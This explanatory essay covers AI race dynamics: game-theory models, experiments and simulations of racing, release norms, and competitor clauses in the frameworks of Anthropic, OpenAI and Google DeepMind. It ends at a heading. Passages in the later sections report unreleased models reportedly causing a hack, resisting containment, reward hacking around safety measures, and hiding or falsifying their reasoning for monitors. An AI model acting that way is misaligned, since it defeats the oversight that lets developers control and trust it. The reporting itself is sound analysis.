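Cheaper computing power could increase or reduce safety. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers get more computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. A government that wants to back the most responsible company would therefore need to know how much more careful that company is than its rivals.

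### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they are both selfish. In the table below, companies A and B can each be careful or rush, and A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
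|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B, so both rush and get 1. If both had been careful, each would have got 3.

Now suppose that rushing alone has a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a likely disaster or a large fine would offset most of the prize.

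| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A's best choice is now to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should be careful when *p* is above one half. This threshold depends on A's payoff from being careful alone. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above three quarters.

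In an assurance game, good evidence that a rival is being careful can be enough to make a company careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by rushing even if it is certain its rival will be careful, so someone has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation in either game: more trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a larger loss when everyone rushes. Drug companies also profit from being first to market, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't abandon safety is that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive.

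Repeated dealings also help companies cooperate, because one that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like an assurance game, in which each company prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Very fast progress would weaken this effect. If one round of automated research might permanently settle who leads, the others may never get the chance to retaliate.

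Whether a firm gains by rushing alone depends mainly on how likely a disaster is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose a speed between zero and a maximum. The danger grows as the leading firm moves further past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start tied cannot sustain permanent joint pacing. When danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms' expectations determine which occurs. When danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Faster safety progress and more patience about future profits also favour pacing. However, tied firms pause only while they are not too far past the threshold, and race once they are well beyond it. Each further step adds no more danger than the last, so firms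 that have already taken most of the risk gain little by stopping.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high compared with profits, firms face an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't properly observe whether a rival has stopped, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping its rivals will stop first.

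This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams were safest when they knew least. But those teams choose once and can't react to one another, so knowing a rival's capability only helps them judge how close the race is. Firms that choose repeatedly can make their own restraint depend on a rival's, but only if they can see what the rival is doing. A company could in principle let outsiders verify that it has stopped a training run without revealing how good its model is.

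Companies may also disagree about which game they are playing, because an executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% will see different payoffs from one who puts it at 50%. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point by letting readers enter their own probability of doom. Persuading the more optimistic executive that the danger is real could encourage cooperation as much as a penalty would.

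Harmful races can persist even when every developer understands the payoffs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, because each would prefer that nobody reached it but wants to be first if someone will.

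### How much speed the contest adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how competition affects developers' caution. In Gan's model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers go faster than they would if they decided together, because each considers only the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe and because each can take the commercial prize from its rivals by arriving earlier.

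In Gan's main case, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%. Devoting more computing power to safety reduces the risk much less if developers continue to race. Raising every developer's share from 5% to 25% still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe.

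The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that they really race that hard. The common rule is also much stricter than "69 months" suggests. In Gan's formula, halving the research share extends the race only from 18 to 22.1 months, because computing power keeps growing. Reaching 69 months requires a research share of about 0.06%, which almost stops capability research at the beginning. The useful result is the comparison between the two causes, though it also depends on the assumed level of danger.

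### What players do in a simulated race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people make the decisions, unlike in models, where everyone follows their incentives exactly. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, usually with two or three people per team. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

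Companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority themselves. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. Several teams often reached the most advanced level on the same final turn, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from getting there. Some players did pause at an earlier stage, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe.

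It is striking that so many of these players raced, because most of the groups knew a good deal about AI, and in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. But the game is weak evidence about real companies. The three facilitators helped design it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players also knew that the game would end that afternoon, whereas a real company that releases a dangerous model has to deal with its customers, staff and regulators afterward.

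Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a more controlled test. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

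The researchers' formulas show which game each group played. If players had to stick to one action throughout, their average payoffs would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe always pays more, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, this is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% sure that the other will, but at 90%, being 3% sure is enough. The incentive to be careful is far stronger at 90%, yet people chose Unsafe almost equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. They chose it more often at 10% (64.0%), but the researchers added that group after seeing how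 the others behaved. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. The link was much weaker in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, and it fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. People who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some circumstances, mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

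All participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin the careful companies along with the careless one. That shared danger might make people more willing to cooperate, or it might convince them that their own caution is pointless.

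Language models are cheap substitutes for human volunteers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models stuck to a narrow range of behaviour.

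Such choices probably don't reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q also changed how a model reacted to different background stories, depending on which letter meant safe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was first, but did the opposite when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk. Results like these are weak evidence of how a company would behave, but they may matter to anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions.

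### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also make companies more careful, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a company adopts a responsible practice, it attracts people who care about that practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

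On this view, the payoff for being the only careful company is higher than it seems, because that company gains staff and sales. If that gain were large enough, even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would choose to be careful.

The recruitment part is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern about safety extends well beyond Anthropic. But their concern had not removed the pressure to keep up that they described.

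Customers are a weaker force. Askell and colleagues explain that customers reward safety when they can judge it and would themselves be harmed by a failure. A business can tell whether a coding assistant deletes its files, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and most of the victims would be other people. Customers therefore push companies towards reliability more than towards preventing catastrophes.

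Companies do copy one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document in May 2024. This fits Amodei's account, but the British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Rivals may have been responding to that request as much as to Anthropic. Publishing a policy also takes fairly little effort, and some of these frameworks allow the company to relax a safeguard if a competitor goes ahead without it.

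A slower pace is much harder to spread by example. When one developer in Gan's model adopts the common pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. In Intelligence Rising, at least one player championed safety in almost every game, but no team held back its most advanced AI. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is somewhat encouraging, because volunteers tended to copy an opponent's last move whether it was Safe or Unsafe. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop part of its work without a binding agreement.

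Any such benefit has to be weighed against the harm of adding a strong competitor. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In Armstrong and colleagues' first case, where nobody's capability is known, a third team lowers everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.33 if *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. To bring it back to 0.5, the newcomer would have to reduce how much every team minds losing by a third. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company. He now wants legislation to control the pace of development, which suggests that he doesn't expect the race to the top to slow it down by itself.

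## How release practices affect rival developers

Developers put pressure on one another mainly through what they release and when. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A company can reduce that pressure by withholding a model, but then its rivals and its government know less about how far AI has come.

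### From the training run to open weights

While a model is in training, rivals know little about it beyond rumours, chip orders and the construction of data centres. If the model stays contained, the developer can stop the run or delete the weights and lose only money and time. But deleting a model doesn't undo a break-in it has already carried out. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

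Delaying pretraining slows capabilities most directly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in general release. Unlike a company that delays pretraining, one that pauses a release already has the model and can use it for its own research.

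Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports, so investors did not seem to mind. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is only weak evidence that a delay doesn't always lower a developer's share price.

The next stage is internal deployment, when rivals can see what the model achieves but can't use it themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Results like these may worry rivals more than a release would, because they can't test the model to find out how far behind they are. The developer can still switch the model off, but it can't easily remove the model's contributions to its code, its experiments and the training of the next model. Anthropic has said it will try waiting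 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones.

With restricted access, a developer lets only selected customers use the model, usually under a contract and with monitoring. Rivals learn roughly what the model can do from those customers and from any published scores, and may start competing for the same customers. The developer can cancel an account at any time, but a customer that has used the model to find a security flaw will still know about it.

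After general release, rivals can buy access to the model, measure it on their own tests, study its behaviour and use its answers for distillation. Commercial pressure is strongest at this stage because rivals' customers can compare products on the same day. The developer can still withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them. But people and rivals keep any answers they saved before a withdrawal.

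Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. Anyone can copy the files and train away the safeguards. Limiting the weights to trusted recipients may not help for long. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Open weights also force companies that sell access to their models to compete with a free product, and make it harder for them to argue that withholding a similar capability protects anyone.

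### Release norms

A release norm is a shared expectation about how and when a developer releases a model, and which tests come first. Most of today's norms began as voluntary habits. A company tests its model against the thresholds in its safety framework, then publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) that describes the tests, the model's failures and the safeguards. Outside groups such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute often test models for days or weeks before release. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR and three other organisations began longer assessments with OpenAI in November 2026.

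These norms first applied to release, when outsiders first encountered a model, and have since spread to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, sets out different safeguards for each of three stages. The company keeps models in sealed test environments during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour once staff use the models, and adds protection against misuse once customers have access.

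Such safeguards cost money, which a rival can save by leaving them out. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra could discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). At that rate, a developer needs 120 units of computing power to do 100 units of work, and a rival without the monitoring can use the other 20 to improve its model.

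Another recent norm is to offer the same model in two versions. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provided for this arrangement. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it calls for classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and allows exemptions for trusted users.

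Releasing a model in two versions lets a company earn money from a dangerous capability without offering it to everyone. It also reduces the business a company loses by being careful. A hospital laboratory blocked by Fable's safeguards can apply for Mythos, when it might otherwise have gone to a competitor with looser filters. However, the arrangement depends on the vetting and the classifiers. Anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards has the same model as the vetted laboratory. Rivals can also copy the arrangement and approve more applicants, which would put pressure on Anthropic to approve more too.

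### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic once seemed to follow a much stricter norm of not advancing the public frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In a March 2023 statement on safety, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

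In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many tests, and some people felt the company had broken a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen said he came away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to go first.

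When asked directly, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, supports this answer, because it limited releases based on how dangerous a model was, not how it ranked against other models.

Anthropic probably intended to show this restraint but never committed to it. Several people independently got the same impression, so Amodei very likely described such a plan, and Anthropic's first releases were consistent with it. But nobody has produced a written promise, and the reported wording would have been hard to apply. Most launches are small steps from the previous best model, so a company can always argue that a launch did not "meaningfully" advance the frontier. People who joined or invested in Anthropic for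 this reason had no text to hold it to when its plans changed. A norm against leading would need a public measure, such as a number of points on a named index, and an end or review date.

The argument has since become more heated. By November 2026 Anthropic had the top public model, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Nolan writes that on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

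### What a company may do if a rival goes ahead

The frameworks of all three leading American developers allow their own caution to depend on what others do. Anthropic's path to this position was the longest. Under its 2023 policy, it would ignore other companies' language models when judging whether its own needed stronger safeguards, reasoning that one dangerous model on the market did not make a second one acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

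In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic still presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind added its own condition in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April.

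Anthropic then dropped its promise to meet its safety standards whatever other developers did, when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but warned that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". So the company dropped the promise around the time it might have had to keep it. This timing doesn't prove that its stated reason was false, because a conflict between safety and competition also becomes easier to see as it gets closer.

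| Company and edition | What others do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
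| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some protections itself | No list like OpenAI's; the company presents these protections as recommendations to the whole industry |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals are close to or at a very high level of capability without a strong case that they are safe | Continue without meeting its own recommendations for the industry | Publish a comparison with rivals, its reasoning and its efforts to get regulation; obtain approval from its board and trust |

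The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a decision to go ahead if it depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, the claim that a company's models add little to the danger that other models already pose. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

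OpenAI still used the 2025 framework to class Astra as Critical, although it had announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk. The rewrite could keep, tighten or remove the clause on rivals. Anthropic (2026) still listed its July edition as current on 2 December.

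Anthropic's policy also commits the company to more caution in some cases, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

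"Highly capable" means either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress has doubled in speed, probably through automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in October, which nearly meets the second condition.

The promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. In November OpenAI released a new model about a week after Anthropic did. Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach the same level, and would struggle to show that every competitor was safe. In that case, Anthropic's policy is only to strongly consider pausing. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic may slow down when no clause requires it, but rivals can't count on that.

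### Arguments over the competitor clauses

Anthropic defends its approach as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. A conditional promise may also be more honest. If everyone expects a company to abandon an unconditional pause as soon as it becomes expensive, the promise protects nobody and may lead governments to think they needn't act.

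The strength of this argument depends on the kind of danger. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a second company that loosens its filters adds little danger, because people who want that help can already get it. But if two companies each run a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The second company adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one. A rival's recklessness is therefore a much better excuse for weak filters against misuse than for running a model that may be misaligned. None of the three frameworks makes this distinction in its clause on rivals.

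Companies also have to judge their rivals' safeguards from outside. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, but a developer can rarely see another's monitoring or internal tests. The people deciding want to release their product, so they are likely to interpret unclear evidence as allowing it. Two companies could each relax a safeguard because of a mistaken belief about the other.

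In the assurance game from the previous section, companies are careful if they expect others to be. A commitment to be at least as careful as rivals therefore gives those rivals a reason to be careful, while a clause that allows a company to be less careful if its rivals are less careful gives them a reason to doubt that their own caution will be returned. Anthropic's policy contains both kinds of clause. OpenAI may also become less careful in response to a rival, but it must stay more protective than that rival, which limits the damage.

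### How small steps add up

A rule about marginal risk can let total risk grow without limit, even if everyone follows it. Suppose each company may release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so if every release adds the full 10%, the risk after *n* releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original level. Five companies that each release two models a year would multiply the risk by about 2.6 in one year.

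The next table compares this with two other cases. In one, every release may add 10% of the original risk and the baseline never moves. In the other, the baseline moves, but better defences cut the current risk by 10% after each release.

| Releases | Baseline moves | Baseline stays fixed | Baseline moves, defences improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
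| 20 | 6.73 | 3.00 | 0.82 |

The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk that precisely. This uncertainty would make the problem worse, because no test could detect a 10% increase and each company could sincerely report that it had added nothing meaningful. Fixing the baseline slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. A limit on total risk would stop it, because a company whose release would exceed the limit would have to wait or improve its safeguards. Such a limit requires someone to add up the risk from all developers, which no company can do alone.

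The last column shows why the ratchet is not inevitable. If banks and software makers use each new model to fix their security flaws before attackers find them, risk may fall despite the releases. This is more plausible for computer security, where a patch can reach millions of machines in days, than for biological weapons, where the defence may be a vaccine that takes months to make.

### Shortened testing and late reports

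The best-documented cases in which a developer seems to have rushed a release are from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

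In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

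Late safety reports are easier to establish, because both dates are public.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | Published when access widened beyond the most expensive subscription |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The March version was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not a frontier model, so it needed no separate card |
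| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's and OpenAI's explanations depend on definitions that the companies control. Many people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro while Google was calling it experimental, so the label made little difference to the risk. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests until the model has been in use for weeks, even if the company ran them on time. Laws now require some of this reporting.

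Anthropic has had lapses too. In its 2024 review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That is a reasonable argument for fewer and better tests, but the longer interval also gives a model more time to change between rounds.

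On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect their weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model made little difference. Even if that is right, a company that changes a standard a week before it has to meet it will struggle to show that its release schedule didn't influence the change.

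These cases show that companies shorten tests and delay reports while they are competing, but not how much of this is due to rivals. A company without competitors would also want revenue, and managers set unrealistic deadlines in every industry. Altman's promise to bring releases forward and the timing of GPT-4o are the clearest signs that rivals matter, because a competitor's schedule seems to have influenced the date in both cases.

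### Models that stay inside the company

More than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

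Her sources gave two main technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include getting round safety measures. Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. Researchers used to read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitor. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

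The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large companies. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

One option under discussion is to reserve the strongest models for internal use and sell only products that draw on them, for example in science or business. That would reduce several risks. Criminals couldn't rent the models, and rivals couldn't distil them and would have no new product to match by a certain date.

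Withholding models would do much less to prevent loss of control. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that misaligned behaviour is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. A model inside the company may be able to influence how its successors are trained, and even the evidence that staff use to judge whether it is safe. Withholding also doesn't prevent theft, and it leaves the strongest AI in the hands of a few companies that could use it to compete with their own customers.

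Withholding a model also makes it harder for rivals to tell how advanced the frontier is, though some information still gets out. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. But the company can redact these reports, and the contents list of the August report identifies one of its two main models only as "Model 2". Rivals can learn from this that the model exists, but can only guess how capable it is.

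When developers can't measure what a rival's model can do, they rely on rumour. In the days before Amodei's November essay, a rumour spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that Anthropic did not confirm it and that some experts thought it was overblown or based on wrong information. Governments would have needed to know immediately if the rumour had been true. If it was false, a rival that believed it might have cut its own tests short to catch up with a model that didn't exist.

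Long delays also make the eventual release more abrupt. The public frontier rose by 19 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, in several steps over about a year, and people had time to find flaws and adjust after each one. If every leading company had kept its models internal for that year and then released them, the whole change would have come at once. OpenAI has long given this as a reason for releasing models gradually. The argument is weaker for a model that its own developer can't control, because the public can't do much to adapt to it.

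A company that withholds a model from the public could still tell its government and its main competitors how the model scored on agreed tests, and let outside assessors confirm the result, while keeping the weights and the training method secret. Rivals would still know they were behind, and some would speed up. But they would be reacting to a measured gap, and the government would have a chance to act before the model, or another company's equivalent, reached the public.

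## Arguments for and against planning a coordinated response

A government that hears about a dangerous model in time can use the warning only if it knows what to do and has the power to do it. The argument for preparing a coordinated response in advance goes roughly like this:

1. Several developers will reach dangerous capabilities within months of one another.
2. A developer that holds back alone pays a high price and removes little of the danger.
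3. The warning before a catastrophe may be short.
4. Tests, laws and international agreements take longer to prepare than the warning will last.
5. A prepared response would prevent more harm than it causes.

So developers and governments should start preparing now. People who make this argument rarely state the fifth premise, although most objections concern it.

The short leads among today's developers support the idea that several will reach similar capabilities at about the same time. The claim that one developer would achieve little by holding back alone is more disputed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy for the Trump administration, disagrees. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow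 down by themselves if they really think their models are dangerous, and that trading some performance for reliability is good business, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

If five developers, rather than the two in the earlier example, each pose an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 22.6%. That chance falls only to 18.5% if one developer stops, but to 5% if four do. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. This is true of a public model that helps people make weapons, because one such model is enough to create the danger. But for independent accidents, an agreement that covered four of the five developers would remove most of the danger.

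Laws take a long time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. As Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies in only four years. Nobody knows how much warning there will be, but one incident in 2026 gives some idea of what a warning looks like and how a company may treat it.

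### The Hugging Face incident

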